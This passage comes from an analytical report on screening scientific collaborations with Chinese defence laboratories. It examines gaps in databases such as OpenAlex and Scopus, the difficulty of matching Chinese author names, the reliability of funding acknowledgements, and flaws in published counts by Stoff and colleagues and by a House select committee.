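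Coverage is much worse for journals in Chinese. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAlex with Wanfang Data, a Chinese commercial database, for 1,987 core journals. OpenAlex covered 734 of the journals (37 per cent) and only 24 per cent of the articles in those 734. It covered six of the 25 aerospace journals. More than 94 per cent of the articles it covered came from a Microsoft database that closed in 2021, so coverage of recent work is especially poor. For many records taken from the English site of a Chinese archive, OpenAlex listed only the first author, which would hide any military co-author listed later.

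The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is the largest collection of Chinese academic literature, and it also keeps authors' names in characters. Arcesati, Chang and colleagues (2023) tried CNKI for *AI Entanglements*, a study of European and Chinese AI research from the Berlin think tank MERICS, but left it out because very few of its AI papers had European or American co-authors. This was sensible for a study of joint papers. An office that wants to know whether a partner's laboratory does defence research needs CNKI more, since the best evidence may be in papers the laboratory wrote for Chinese readers, without foreign co-authors. In 2023 CNKI cut many foreign subscribers off from parts of its collection, including theses and conference papers, so the office should ask its library what its subscription still covers.

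### Missing and mistaken affiliations

A database is useful for screening only if it links each author to the right institution. Borrego and Urbano cite a study in which more than 60 per cent of OpenAlex's records lacked institutions for some or all of their authors. The problem was worst for older papers and for the social sciences and humanities, so recent computer science papers should have fewer gaps.

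But OpenAlex has also been missing institutions for many recent papers. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined 13.5 million journal articles from 25 publishers. In OpenAlex's September 2025 release, 95 per cent of the articles from 2023 had an institution, but only 61 per cent of those from 2025 did. A new version of OpenAlex in November lowered coverage further, leaving only 6.3 per cent of Elsevier's 2025 articles with an institution. Affiliations are probably missing partly because Elsevier and Springer Nature don't pass them on to Crossref, the DOI registry from which OpenAlex takes much of its data.

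OpenAlex seems to have repaired most of this damage. In October 2026 Lovakov and Sterligov counted the papers of 200 German institutions in 630 journals for which OpenAlex and Scopus listed nearly the same total number of papers. OpenAlex had 6.8 per cent fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus, and 9.2 per cent fewer for Elsevier's journals. However, OpenAlex data downloaded in December 2025 would have shown a steep fall in joint papers with Chinese universities in 2025 even if the real number had not changed.

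The two databases ranked the German institutions almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.993, so OpenAlex is good enough to establish which institutions publish most. It can't reliably show that an institution has published nothing, since it had no papers from the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology in these journals, while Scopus had 159. Scopus also has gaps. *Red alert* (2025) found millions of Scopus records that give an affiliation but no country, and a search for papers "from China" would miss any Chinese ones among them.

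False affiliations are worse than missing ones for the person under scrutiny. Borrego and Urbano report a check in which OpenAlex found 93 per cent of the papers from the French engineering school École des Ponts, but 24 per cent of the papers it returned belonged to other institutions. They also found an article whose author OpenAlex had affiliated with bodies named in the article's funding section and with an unrelated South Korean drug company. Such errors spread to author profiles. Borrego's listed eight wrong "past institutions" and Urbano's listed 11. If OpenAlex did the same with a naval research office that a scientist had thanked for a grant, the scientist's profile would show a military employer.

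Universities can also change their own records. Scopus lets them add departments and laboratories to their profiles, and since 2026 paying members of OpenAlex have been able to link papers to their own profiles. This usually improves the data, because librarians know their own institutions. But if a university leaves a defence laboratory out of its Scopus profile, some counts will exclude that laboratory's papers.

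### Recorded and unrecorded funders

A military link can also appear in a paper's funding acknowledgements. Kramer and de Jonge (2026), in *Funding metadata in OpenAlex*, re-examined 5,004 papers from Dutch Research Council grants. When they first examined these papers in 2022, Crossref had some funding information for 67 per cent of them and named the council correctly for only 53 per cent. In February 2026, after OpenAlex had begun to extract funders from the full text of papers, it had funding information for 78 per cent, about the same as Scopus.

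This test counted a paper as covered if the database had any funding information for it. Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026), in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, read the acknowledgements themselves for 250 papers from Web of Science and 100 each from OpenAlex and Dimensions. They had first cleaned up the Web of Science funder names with their own software.

| Database | Dutch papers with any funding information | Actual funders found (recall) | Listed funders that were right (precision) |
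|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 83.1% | 73% | 96% |
| Dimensions | 81.1% | 60% | 86% |
| Scopus | 78.1% | not tested | not tested |
| OpenAlex | 78.0% | 64% | 95% |

The funders a database names are usually correct, but a record that names none is weak evidence that the paper had no funder, since even Web of Science had the complete list for only 54 per cent of the papers. The figures for OpenAlex predate most of its text extraction, so its recall has probably improved.

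The improvement will vary by country. Kramer and de Jonge found that OpenAlex had extracted text from 78 per cent of the articles that publishers made free to read and from none of the paywalled ones. *Open funding metadata* (Kramer, 2026) lists the funders that supply grant data directly to OpenAlex, which include the US Department of Defense but no Chinese body. Military grants are therefore likely to be easier to find for American laboratories than for Chinese ones.

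Researchers who don't trust the funder field can search by affiliation alone. Probasco and Toney (2024), in *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations*, did this for the US military and found 136,008 papers from 2000 to 2021. They had to clean up the institutions' names by hand and did so only for the 200 most frequent, which covered 74 per cent of the papers. Their count leaves out university papers that the Pentagon funded but did not help to write.

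### What counts as an AI paper

Arcesati and colleagues searched the full texts of papers for a long list of AI keywords, including "algorithm", which appears in almost any branch of computing. The search found about as many papers as OpenAlex had automatically labelled as artificial intelligence. To avoid false positives, they counted only papers that had both a keyword and the label, which left 36,951 papers by European and Chinese institutions from 2017 to 2022.

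Two sets of similar size may contain different papers. Suppose the keywords and the label each select 1,000 papers, with 600 in both sets. A study that requires both will report 600 AI papers, and one that accepts either will report 1,400. Both counts are valid, but a reader who compares them may think collaboration has more than doubled.

Even the strict version includes papers that many AI researchers would not consider AI research. *AI Entanglements* gives a 2017 paper on "Integrated Missile Guidance and Control", by researchers at Beijing Institute of Technology and Cranfield University, as an example of AI research with the Chinese military. The paper's subject is plainly military, but most people would call it control engineering.

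Limits on the number of authors per paper also affect the totals. Exiger's *Mapping the Research Security Landscape*, an analysis by a company that sells risk-screening software, found 92,301 papers that 30 American universities had written with institutions linked to the Section 1286 list. About 9.9 per cent had more than 50 authors. Stoff and colleagues, whose limit was 15 authors, and Arcesati and colleagues, whose limit was 20, would have excluded all of those. Each limit is reasonable, but it makes little sense to compare totals that use different ones.

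### From a name to a person

Every database also needs a way to determine which papers under one name belong to the same person. This is called author name disambiguation, and most systems follow roughly the same steps.

1. Group the papers by name, so that every paper by a "Wei Zhang" goes into one pile.
2. Compare the papers in the pile two at a time. Do the two papers share a co-author or an institution? Does one cite the other? Are the subjects alike? An email address or an ORCID, a personal identifier that researchers can register for free, is better evidence where it exists.
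3. Decide whether each pair is a match. Some systems accept a single shared feature, and others add up a score.
4. Cluster the matches. If paper A matches B, and B matches C, all three usually go to one author, even if A and C have nothing in common.

ORCID identifiers would make most of this unnecessary, but few records have them. Exiger found them on about 5 per cent of the author entries in its data, and according to *How to build an Open Science Monitor based on publications?* (2025), most authors have none.

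Chinese names are hard to match to individuals because international databases print them in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Roman letters, without tone marks. The different names 王伟, 王威 and 王维 all become "Wang Wei". Surnames don't help much, since the 100 most common cover about 87 per cent of China's population. In 2011, "Y. Wang" was the most prolific name in science, with 11 papers a day.

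In *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, She, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how writing Chinese names in pinyin affects software that identifies authors. They ran the same software on the names from 65,241 CNKI physics papers, in characters and in pinyin. The 81,177 different names in characters became 68,601 in pinyin. The software treats two authors with the same name as one person if they share a co-author or have similar affiliations, if their papers are very similar in content, or if one cites the other. When it assigned all the papers under a name to one person, it did so in most cases because of shared co-authors.

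Two native speakers of Chinese then judged 80 pairs of papers, half of which the software had assigned to one person and half to two. With names in characters, the software made no false merges, and with names in pinyin its precision was 95 per cent. It failed much more often to match papers by the same person. Its recall in characters was 80 per cent, which implies that ten of the 40 pairs it had kept apart were by the same person. A screener may therefore find no military links in a profile because some of the person's papers are missing from it.

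The pinyin result is also too favorable. Both papers in every pair had the same author name in characters, so the test left out people such as 王伟 and 王威, whose names match only in pinyin. The rule for affiliations is loose too, since it treats two institutions as the same if their names score above 0.6 on a measure of spelling similarity. Xi'an University of Technology (西安理工大学) and Xi'an Technological University (西安工业大学), which the Section 1286 list also mixes up, share four of their six characters, in the same positions. They score 0.67 on the simplest version of the measure, so the rule would treat a Zhang Wei at each as one person.

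Other studies report error rates by the origin of the name. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015) tested the older practice of matching authors by surname and initials. In biology, people with Asian surnames were 17 per cent of all authors but 62 to 69 per cent of those the method misidentified. *A Knowledge Graph Embeddings based Approach for Author Name Disambiguation using Literals* (2022) examined 50 false merges by newer software, and most again involved names such as "Wang J" and "Li Y". Merging only identical full names would have removed these errors, but it would not separate two people who are both named "Wei Zhang".

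Error rates also depend on the collection of papers. According to *ORCID-linked labeled data for evaluating author name disambiguation at scale* (2021), Author-ity, a leading method, was relatively weak at finding all the papers by authors with Chinese and Korean names. On an easier set of authors, it did very well on those same groups compared with simpler methods. An office therefore can't apply a vendor's accuracy figure for American medical researchers, for example, to Chinese engineers.

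An invented example shows what both kinds of error do to a screening. Four papers have an author called Wei Zhang.

| Paper | Year | Wei Zhang's affiliation | Co-author | Subject | Real author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2021 | A hospital in Chengdu | Na Li | Finding tumours in scans | 张伟 |
| B | 2022 | NUDT | Na Li | Finding vehicles in aerial images | 张薇 |
| C | 2019 | PLA Air Force Engineering University | Jun Ma | Radar tracking | 张炜 |
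| D | 2024 | A civilian university in Hangzhou | Hui Chen | Traffic forecasting | 张炜 |

The software assigns papers A and B to one person because both have a co-author called Na Li. But the two Na Lis are different people, and the hospital researcher now appears to have worked for the Chinese military. Papers C and D have no co-author, institution or subject in common, so the software assigns them to two people. An office that checks the traffic researcher in Hangzhou finds no defence history, although that researcher was at an air force university in 2019. The software reports the correct number of authors, three, but all three profiles are wrong.

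The Chinese characters would separate A from B. They would also show that C and D have the same name on them, which is a reason to check whether one person wrote both. Many Chinese authors print their names in characters on their Chinese-language papers or laboratory websites. A match isn't proof, though, because many people share a name in characters too. *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?* (2018) matched authors automatically by full name and main institution, but its researchers still had to sort out 120,953 ambiguous records by hand.

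### Second affiliations and old ones

Even after the office has identified the right author, that author may have more than one employer. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), which analysed 74,029 papers on computational linguistics, found 378,906 affiliations for 332,008 author entries, or about one extra affiliation for every seven entries. A second affiliation may reflect a joint appointment, a visiting post or a doctorate with supervisors at two universities, or the author may have changed jobs before the paper came out.

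Authors with more than one affiliation affect what counts as a collaboration. Exiger counts a paper if at least one author belongs to one of the American universities and at least one belongs to a listed institution, so a single author with both addresses would satisfy the rule without having worked with anyone. *AI Entanglements* lists the University of Salamanca among both the European and the Chinese affiliations for a 2019 paper on missile guidance. This could come from an author with addresses in Spain and at NUDT or from an error in the table, and only the paper itself would settle which.

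Visiting researchers cause the opposite problem. A PLA officer who spends a year at a foreign university, as many did in Joske's study of PLA scientists abroad, may list only the host university on papers from that year. The home institution then appears only on earlier or later papers, so an office that checks only the year of the visit will miss it.

So the office has to date each affiliation. The database year is only a rough guide, since OpenAlex generally uses the year of first online publication and Scopus the year of the formal issue. It can also be badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a 2012 article that OpenAlex had dated 2026. A better date is the day the journal received the paper or the authors first posted it as a preprint, because this is closer to when they did the work.

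The office can then sort the papers by submission date. If a scientist names NUDT on a paper submitted in March 2021 and a civilian university on every paper submitted since May 2022, the move probably happened in between. A "present address" footnote or an official staff page may narrow the dates further. One old paper from a defence university shows where somebody once studied or worked, which is a fair reason to ask about it, but it isn't evidence that the person does defence research now.

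### Language models as readers

Large language models can extract affiliations from a paper's text when a database has none. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) took affiliations from OpenAlex where it could and used Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, to extract the rest from the first page of each paper. People looked up those the model could not identify. The paper then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to merge different versions of the same name, and Llama to assign each institution to a country.

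The study of computational linguistics papers gave its model less to decide. Gemma, Google's open model, extracted the authors, affiliations and countries printed at the top of each paper, and found affiliations for 73,501 of the 74,029 papers. The researchers then reduced 50,076 spellings to 18,108 institutions with a written list of alternative names and the ROR register of research organisations. This is the better division of labour, because anyone can open the list and correct it, while nobody can inspect why a model decided that two names were the same. (The list also folds company laboratories into their parent companies, and a screener would have to undo the same step for defence laboratories.)

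Neither exercise shows how often a model matches names correctly. Coverage of 99 per cent means that the model gave an answer for nearly every paper, and some of those answers may be wrong. When Dalsgaard and colleagues asked language models to judge whether their software had matched funders correctly, the models tended to confuse different organisations or give wrong answers with great confidence, so the team relied on fixed rules and manual checks. Rule-based software is still an alternative to language models for matching names. *From raw affiliations to organization identifiers* (2025) describes one such program, AffRo, which cleans the text, looks for matching words in ROR and then resolves the unclear cases.

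The instructions given to a language model can cause as much trouble as the model itself. *RATE* (2026), a system for finding peer reviewers, prompts a language model to treat authors with the same name and main institution as one person. At a large Chinese university, this rule would merge every Wei Zhang, including one in a defence laboratory and one in the medical school. It would also split anyone who changed jobs into separate people. In reviewer selection, such mistakes lead to a badly chosen expert, but in a screening tool they could lead to a false accusation.

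Translation can also introduce errors, and researchers seem to have tested it little for Chinese institutions. She and colleagues would not use Google Translate even for personal names, because it handles proper nouns poorly, and built their own table of 8,105 characters instead. Current models are much stronger than the ones in these studies and probably make fewer mistakes. An office could check this in a day by collecting 200 Chinese institution names with known English equivalents, including hard cases such as the two universities in Xi'an and laboratories whose English titles omit "national defence", and counting the model's errors. The model should also be allowed to answer that it doesn't know.

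### Checks before trusting a count

The office should first check how much the database has missed. Many laboratories list their publications on their own websites, so the office can take 50 papers from one of these lists and count how many the database contains under the right institution. If it finds 35, the database's recall for that laboratory is about 70 per cent.

If a laboratory has no page listing its publications, comparing two databases can show roughly how many papers both have missed. Suppose OpenAlex has 80 of the laboratory's papers, Scopus has 90, and 60 are in both. Scopus then has three-quarters of the papers in OpenAlex. If it also has three-quarters of everything the laboratory published, the true total is 90 divided by 0.75, or 120. The two databases together hold 110 papers, so about ten are in neither. The real number is probably higher, because both databases tend to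 miss the same obscure journals.

To check for false links, the office has to open the papers. It should draw a random sample of flagged papers and compare the printed affiliation with the one in the database. Even if a sample of 60 papers contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 5 per cent, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size. By the same rule, She and colleagues measured perfect precision on 40 merged pairs, but the true error rate could be as high as 7.5 per cent.

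Repeating the count with a different way of matching names is also worthwhile. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), a study of scientists who narrowly won or missed grants, did this with several methods and then once more without common Chinese and Korean surnames. Its conclusions held each time. A screener can't drop people with common surnames, because that would discard much of the evidence, but can check whether a link remains when the software requires more than a shared name and one shared co-author. If it doesn't, someone has to look up the characters in the person's name.

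The office should save the search terms, the limit on authors, the date of the download and a copy of the results. OpenAlex changes constantly, and a scientist who disputes a flag in 2027 is entitled to see the record that produced it in 2026.

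## What co-authorship and funding acknowledgements show

The research office now has a set of papers that list both a defence laboratory and a foreign university. Such papers are the usual evidence for the third claim on the ladder, that the two sides worked together on a piece of research. They are strong evidence in one respect, because the authors published them under their own names. But an author list shows only that several people agreed to share the credit, which people earn in very different ways.

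### What a joint paper can mean

| What happened | What the paper may show | What probably passed between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups did the research together | Several authors on each side, both with credit for experiments or analysis; earlier joint papers | Methods, unpublished results and practical skill |
| A student or visitor from the laboratory worked abroad | One author with two addresses; thanks for a scholarship | Training in the host group's methods |
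| An author changed jobs before the paper came out | One author with a new address and no colleagues there | Whatever that person learned in the old job |
| One side supplied data, samples or computing time | Credit for "data" or "resources" only; thanks to a named facility | The data, or the results of using the machine |
| Somebody added a name out of courtesy | A senior author with no stated task, or only "supervision" | Possibly nothing |

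Many journals print a statement of who did what, and the office should read that first. If there is no statement, as is usual for AI conference papers, the office can check the affiliation footnotes, preprint versions, the history of any shared code, or the thesis of a student who took part. Counting joint papers also helps, because one in ten years may be a favour, while twelve by the same four people show a working partnership.

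Stoff and colleagues describe a paper on stretchable electronics by a Stanford professor and a researcher at a defence laboratory for micro- and nanofabrication that Peking University shares with Shanghai Jiao Tong. The researcher had been a postdoc in the professor's group before the move to Peking University. The paper acknowledges funding from Chinese sources as well as the US Air Force, so some of the work probably took place after the move. If it listed no Chinese grants, a reader might reasonably suppose that the two had finished the work in California and that the laboratory was only the researcher's new affiliation.

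The last column of the table matters most to Stoff and colleagues. They argue that published papers leave out raw data, details of technique and the experience of doing the work, and that China would have little reason to send so many students abroad if reading journals were enough. This is a fair point, but it limits what anyone can learn by counting papers, since each paper adds one to the total whether it brought a defence laboratory years of know-how or nothing.

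Funding acknowledgements need the same care, because a grant usually supports one or two of a paper's authors and the paper can thank a funder that had no dealings with the rest. In one of the study's examples, a University of Florida professor wrote about radar target detection with three researchers from Xidian University's radar signal processing laboratory, a designated defence laboratory. Readers who look up the paper's grant numbers would find that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $270,000 for civilian research on helping car radars work near one another. They would also find that one of the Chinese grants had an apparently military purpose, research on radar signals in "deception jamming", in which a target misleads the radar looking for it.

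Stoff and colleagues conclude that the American research "is being used" to improve Chinese military radar, but their evidence shows only that a defence laboratory with an interest in jamming helped to write the paper and had a military reason to want the results. Showing that any radar uses those results would take a different kind of record.

### From 50,000 papers to 313

Stoff and colleagues have made the best-documented attempt to count such papers. They searched Dimensions for work published between January 2019 and July 2025.

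| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| List laboratories known or suspected to do defence research | Over 200 laboratories |
| Collect the English names under which they publish | Over 300 names |
| Search for papers with an author at any of them | Over 50,000 papers |
| Keep papers with an author at an American institution | About 2,000 |
| Drop papers with more than 15 authors, and laboratories without an official designation | 1,793 |
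| Keep papers that credit one of four US federal agencies | 313 |

Stoff and colleagues searched only for English names because they lacked the resources to look for every Chinese name in Chinese databases. They also dropped laboratories that did not seem to publish in English. These limits probably excluded few joint papers, since such papers seldom appear only in Chinese. The search missed more because some authors name only their university, not their laboratory.

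The study's appendix counts 52,703 papers by the 45 laboratories that remained after the later checks. Of these, 1,793 (about 3.4 per cent) have American co-authors and 313 (about 0.6 per cent) acknowledge federal funding. The study hardly discusses these proportions. Papers with American co-authors are a small part of what the laboratories publish, but they may be more valuable to the laboratories than their number suggests.

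The next cut applied two rules and removed about 200 papers, but the study does not give separate figures for each rule. The check on designations follows from the study's question. The limit of 15 authors was meant to leave out people who had no real exchange with each other. It suits particle physics, where a paper may have hundreds of authors. In AI it could also remove important papers, because papers on large models and test collections often have dozens of authors who did work closely together. An office checking one laboratory should read its papers with long author lists instead of discarding them.

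The last filter keeps papers that credit the NSF, the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense or the National Institutes of Health. A few others credit NASA or the Department of Agriculture. Some of the remaining 1,480 papers may also have received federal funding that the database did not record.

The counts also contain small errors. The Naval Research Laboratory has four papers among the 313 but only three in the full set of 1,793, and the Army Research Laboratory has three among the 313 but only two in the full set. The 313 papers are part of the full set, so at least one figure in each pair is wrong. The errors don't affect the study's conclusions, but they are easy to catch and worth checking for in such tables.

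### How much of it is AI

Four laboratories account for nearly 37 per cent of the 1,793 papers. Three are in materials science and together account for a third of the collection: the powder metallurgy laboratory at Central South University (285 papers), a laboratory for solidifying metals at Northwestern Polytechnical University (213) and the welding laboratory at Harbin Institute of Technology (102). The fourth, a computational physics laboratory that belongs to China's nuclear weapons complex, has 62.

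Individual researchers also have a large effect on the counts. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, ranks first in the study with 88 papers, and one materials scientist there is an author of 54. The university's rank therefore mostly reflects the habits of one productive professor and is weak evidence about its other departments.

Stoff and colleagues do not count the AI papers separately. Judging by the laboratories' names, fewer than ten of the 45 work on subjects close to AI, such as image processing, radar signals or information systems. The figure of 1,793 therefore mainly measures collaboration in materials research and is not good evidence about AI.

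The study describes two AI papers in some detail. In one, a Syracuse University professor and researchers from Xidian's radar laboratory used a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes sequences, to track moving targets. An $800,000 US Air Force grant supported the research, and the paper also acknowledges a Chinese programme that brings foreign experts to Chinese universities. The professor has held an honorary post at Xidian. The subject, the two institutions and the funding all support the third claim, which makes this about as clear an example of it as public records provide.

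The other paper is harder to interpret. Researchers at Berkeley, Princeton, Peking University and the computational physics laboratory used AI to simulate the behaviour of very large, complex materials. The Chinese co-author also studies how metals respond to shock, which is relevant to explosives and nuclear weapons. The American funders wanted better tools for simulating physical and chemical systems in general. The same software can serve both interests.

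This paper also acknowledges a gift to Princeton from iFlytek, a Chinese AI company. The United States put iFlytek on its Entity List in 2019 for supporting Chinese surveillance. In the collection, 11 Princeton papers published between July 2020 and January 2023 acknowledge a gift from the company. Princeton told Reuters that the gift supported one professor's basic research. Stoff and colleagues accept that some later papers may simply result from a one-time grant, so the date of the gift matters more than the dates of the papers. A screener who counted 11 links to iFlytek may have counted one payment 11 times.

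### What the $943.5 million measures

The study reports that the US government has allocated at least $943.5 million to research involving these laboratories since 2019. This is the combined value of the grants that the 313 papers acknowledge. The money went to American institutions, and the study does not suggest that the Chinese laboratories received it, although a hurried reader could easily think so.

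The sum includes the full value of a grant even if only one joint paper acknowledges it. The NSF accounts for $676.5 million, or nearly 72 per cent, and many of its awards pay for large research centres or for facilities that scientists across the country share. One example is ACCESS, a national network of computing resources. A paper that acknowledges ACCESS used some of its computing time, which cost a tiny fraction of the award. The NSF's total comes to about $3.9 million per paper, compared with about $240,000 for the Army, most likely because the NSF funds bigger projects that each produce many more papers.

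Stoff and colleagues recognised this problem in the most extreme cases. They left out $247 billion in contracts to run Energy Department facilities, including national laboratories, because counting them would have been misleading. They also left out a $69.8 million Air Force fellowship programme that one paper acknowledged as a whole. The same reasoning applies to awards for a shared NSF centre, but they kept those in.

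Other gaps make the figure too low. Some authors do not name their funders, others name the agency without a grant number, and the study could not find the value of ten grants. The contracts for national laboratories also paid for some of the joint work, though nobody can say how much.

An invented example shows how the two errors compare. A $20 million centre grant supports 400 papers, two of which have a co-author at a defence laboratory. Three other joint papers each used $50,000 from grants that their authors forgot to mention. If every paper from the centre cost the same, the five joint papers together cost $250,000, with $100,000 from the centre and $150,000 from the forgotten grants. The study's method would report $20 million, 80 times the actual cost. If a $100,000 grant had instead paid for only the centre's two joint papers, the method would report $100,000 and miss more than half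 of the money.

The study's caveats cover only the money it missed. "At least" is correct for the combined value of the grants, because any missed grant would raise it. It is almost certainly wrong for spending on joint research, because so much of the total comes from large shared awards. Some of the money is also older than the study's period. Pentagon grant numbers include the fiscal year of the award, and the Air Force grant behind the target-tracking paper, FA9550-16-1-0077, is from 2016.

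A better estimate would divide each grant by the number of papers that acknowledge it and count only the joint papers' share. It would still be rough, because papers differ in cost and grants also pay for students and equipment. For a decision about one laboratory, the office can ignore the dollar amounts and check which grant supported which author.

### Two errors in a congressional report

*Fox in the Henhouse*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in September 2025, gives a broader count. The committee found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved partners in China. In more than 700 of them, the partner belonged to what it calls China's defence research and industrial base.

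That phrase covers the PLA, state arms companies and defence laboratories, but also every university that SASTIND, the defence science agency, helps to run. This wider definition greatly increases the count. Stoff and colleagues found 87 papers from a six-and-a-half-year period that credited the Pentagon and had an author at one of the 45 laboratories they examined. The committee found at least eight times as many from a two-year period. Both counts can be correct, but most of the papers the committee counted show only that the partner's university does defence research somewhere.

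The figures also vary between accounts. The report gives "over 700" defence-linked papers and "over 300" grants. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gives about 800 papers and more than $2.5 billion in funding, and the committee repeated the figure of 800 when it announced *Containment Breach*, a companion report on the Energy Department. The Independent reported about 700 grants. The figures may come from different versions of the same data, so anyone who quotes one should name the document it came from.

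Defense News, which also spoke to university representatives on condition of anonymity, described two mistakes in the report. Committee officials declined to comment on the mistakes.

The first concerns the Wuhan National Laboratory for Optoelectronics. According to Defense News, the report presented the laboratory as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, when it had supported only one of them, and that essay had no American authors or federal funding. But the report itself states that at least nine projects funded by the US Navy or Air Force had involved the laboratory's researchers, and it isn't clear whether the nine essays are those projects or part of one of them. Either way, this error is easy to make with a collection. Journals sometimes publish several short essays as a single article, and a database then combines all the authors and funders in one record. An American who wrote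 one essay can then seem to have worked with a Chinese laboratory that supported another. So the office should check that the two parties and the funder belong to the same piece of work.

In its second mistake, the report counted a paper on single-electron transistors, tiny devices that control current one electron at a time, as Pentagon-funded research. Defense News found that the paper, by an author with ties to the Chinese military, only referred to other work that the Pentagon had funded. Software that searches a whole document for "Office of Naval Research" will find the name in references and discussions of earlier results as well as in the acknowledgements. Researchers can avoid this mistake by finding the sentence that names the funder and confirming that it describes support for the paper itself.

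The report says that the Navy funded a paper on the mathematics of sequential decisions, written with authors at Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong, to achieve "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems", which is the title of the grant. The paper studies how to detect Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions under uncertainty that AI researchers use for many purposes. The office needs to check both the grant title, which shows what the funder hoped for, and the paper's abstract, which shows what the researchers did.

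Acknowledgements of facilities can also mislead. The report raises concerns about an Army-funded paper by researchers at MIT and Peking University because it acknowledged two TianHe supercomputers, which the PLA's NUDT developed. That acknowledgement is a reason to ask who could see the data on those machines, but it does not make the military university a partner in the research.

The committee's report and the study by Stoff and colleagues are not independent confirmation of each other, because the committee thanks Stoff and his co-author LJ Eads for data and software, and both projects used Dimensions. The two still disagree about the powder metallurgy laboratory, the most prolific one. The committee says the laboratory's official Chinese name includes "national defense". Stoff and colleagues, writing five months later, found that wording in only one Chinese source, a scientific article.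 Their account deserves more trust because it is more cautious and explains its evidence.

Two mistakes among 1,400 papers do not establish an error rate, because nobody has published a check of a random sample. They matter more now that the Pentagon wants to automate such screening. An inspector general found that the Pentagon had not asked for enough staff to review disclosures on more than 27,000 academic awards. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its AI office to identify automatic vetting tools. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Defense News that investigators had earlier mistaken co-authorship for direct contact or shared data, and old ties for current ones, and that software trained on the same records could repeat these mistakes. Stoff, who wants much tighter controls, also thinks people must check what the software finds.

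### Studies that start from AI

The business intelligence firm Strategy Risks studied two Chinese state-backed AI laboratories, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI) and Zhejiang Lab, for the Human Rights Foundation. The foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) reports that the laboratories have written about 3,000 papers with foreign researchers since 2020. Their partners include MIT, Stanford and Oxford.

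The study is mainly about surveillance, but it also reports military links. SAIRI's director came from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence company, and Zhejiang Lab has partnerships with six PLA institutes. Such links support claims about the institutions, but they don't show that the 3,000 papers had anything to do with the PLA.

The foundation says that American defence and health funding "reached" Chinese surveillance partners. Its evidence for SAIRI is 13 acknowledgements of the NSF, three of the National Institutes of Health and one of the Office of Naval Research. An acknowledgement on a joint paper normally means that the American authors had the grant. Strategy Risks says that Chinese laboratories are rarely direct recipients, and its main concern is that they gain knowledge without receiving any money. That concern is reasonable, but "reached" is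 the wrong word for it because it suggests that the laboratories received the funding.

A British case provides better evidence of a formal tie. A $13 million programme at the University of Bath, which worked on recognising people by the way they walk, listed Zhejiang Lab as an international partner. A named partner has agreed to a relationship, which goes further than co-authoring a paper. The $13 million is the budget of the whole programme, not just its work with Zhejiang Lab.

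Descriptions of the research also need checking. The foundation describes AlphaTracker, software by researchers at MIT, Johns Hopkins and elsewhere, as capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". Neuroscientists use it to follow laboratory mice on video. Methods for tracking mice can help to track people, but readers should be told that the research involved mice.

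The older study of European and Chinese AI co-authorship by Arcesati and colleagues is now mostly useful as history and as an example of method. They counted links between institutions instead of papers. A paper written by three Chinese institutions and two European ones counts as six links between the two sides, and additional authors from the same institution don't add any. The total number of links is therefore much larger than the number of papers.

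They also assigned every company laboratory to the country of its parent company, so a paper by Huawei staff in Germany and a German university counts as European-Chinese collaboration, even if the authors work in the same city. This makes sense for studying corporate influence, but a joint paper need not involve sending anything to China.

One of their tables, headed "Co-authoring AI research with the Chinese military", lists nine example papers. Four have an author at NUDT or the PLA Information Engineering University, which belong to the armed forces. The other five have authors at civilian universities or companies with defence ties, among them Beihang and Beijing Institute of Technology. According to a note under the table, it covers institutions that the military controls or that have links to it, which is a weaker claim than the heading makes. The method can also reveal military links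 on the European side. In one of the four papers, on finding buildings in aerial images, the PLA university's European partner was the Universität der Bundeswehr München, which trains officers for the German armed forces.

The same study found a few joint laboratories, which are stronger evidence of a relationship than any number of separate papers. One is a neuroinformatics laboratory run by Technische Universität Berlin and Northwestern Polytechnical University, which builds on 20 years of collaboration and seems to focus heavily on drones. Arcesati and colleagues note that nearly all of its publications and patents have come out in China. The innocent explanations in the table above are unlikely to account for a shared institution with its own name, a long history and a military-relevant subject.

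### Reading American papers the same way

The US military is easier to study, because its laboratories publish under their own names. Probasco and Toney's study for CSET, the Georgetown research centre, covered every field of science, not only AI. Among 100,158 papers with an author tied to the Pentagon, about 86 per cent had an author at one of its own organisations, such as the Naval Research Laboratory. Another 12 per cent had one at a research centre that the Pentagon sponsors but a university or other outside body runs, and 2 per cent had both. These centres, which include Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, are the closest American counterpart to a defence laboratory inside a Chinese university, and their status is public.

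About 31 per cent of the papers had a co-author from outside the Pentagon's network, and in 83 per cent of those cases the outsider came from a university. That is roughly 26,000 papers. Treating every university that co-wrote a paper with a military laboratory as a military partner would therefore include a large number of universities, many of them in Europe, since the European Union is the Pentagon researchers' most frequent foreign partner. China comes fourth, after Britain and Canada, although papers with Chinese co-authors have declined since 2019. Military medical institutions are also among the biggest publishers, so much of this research is presumably medical.

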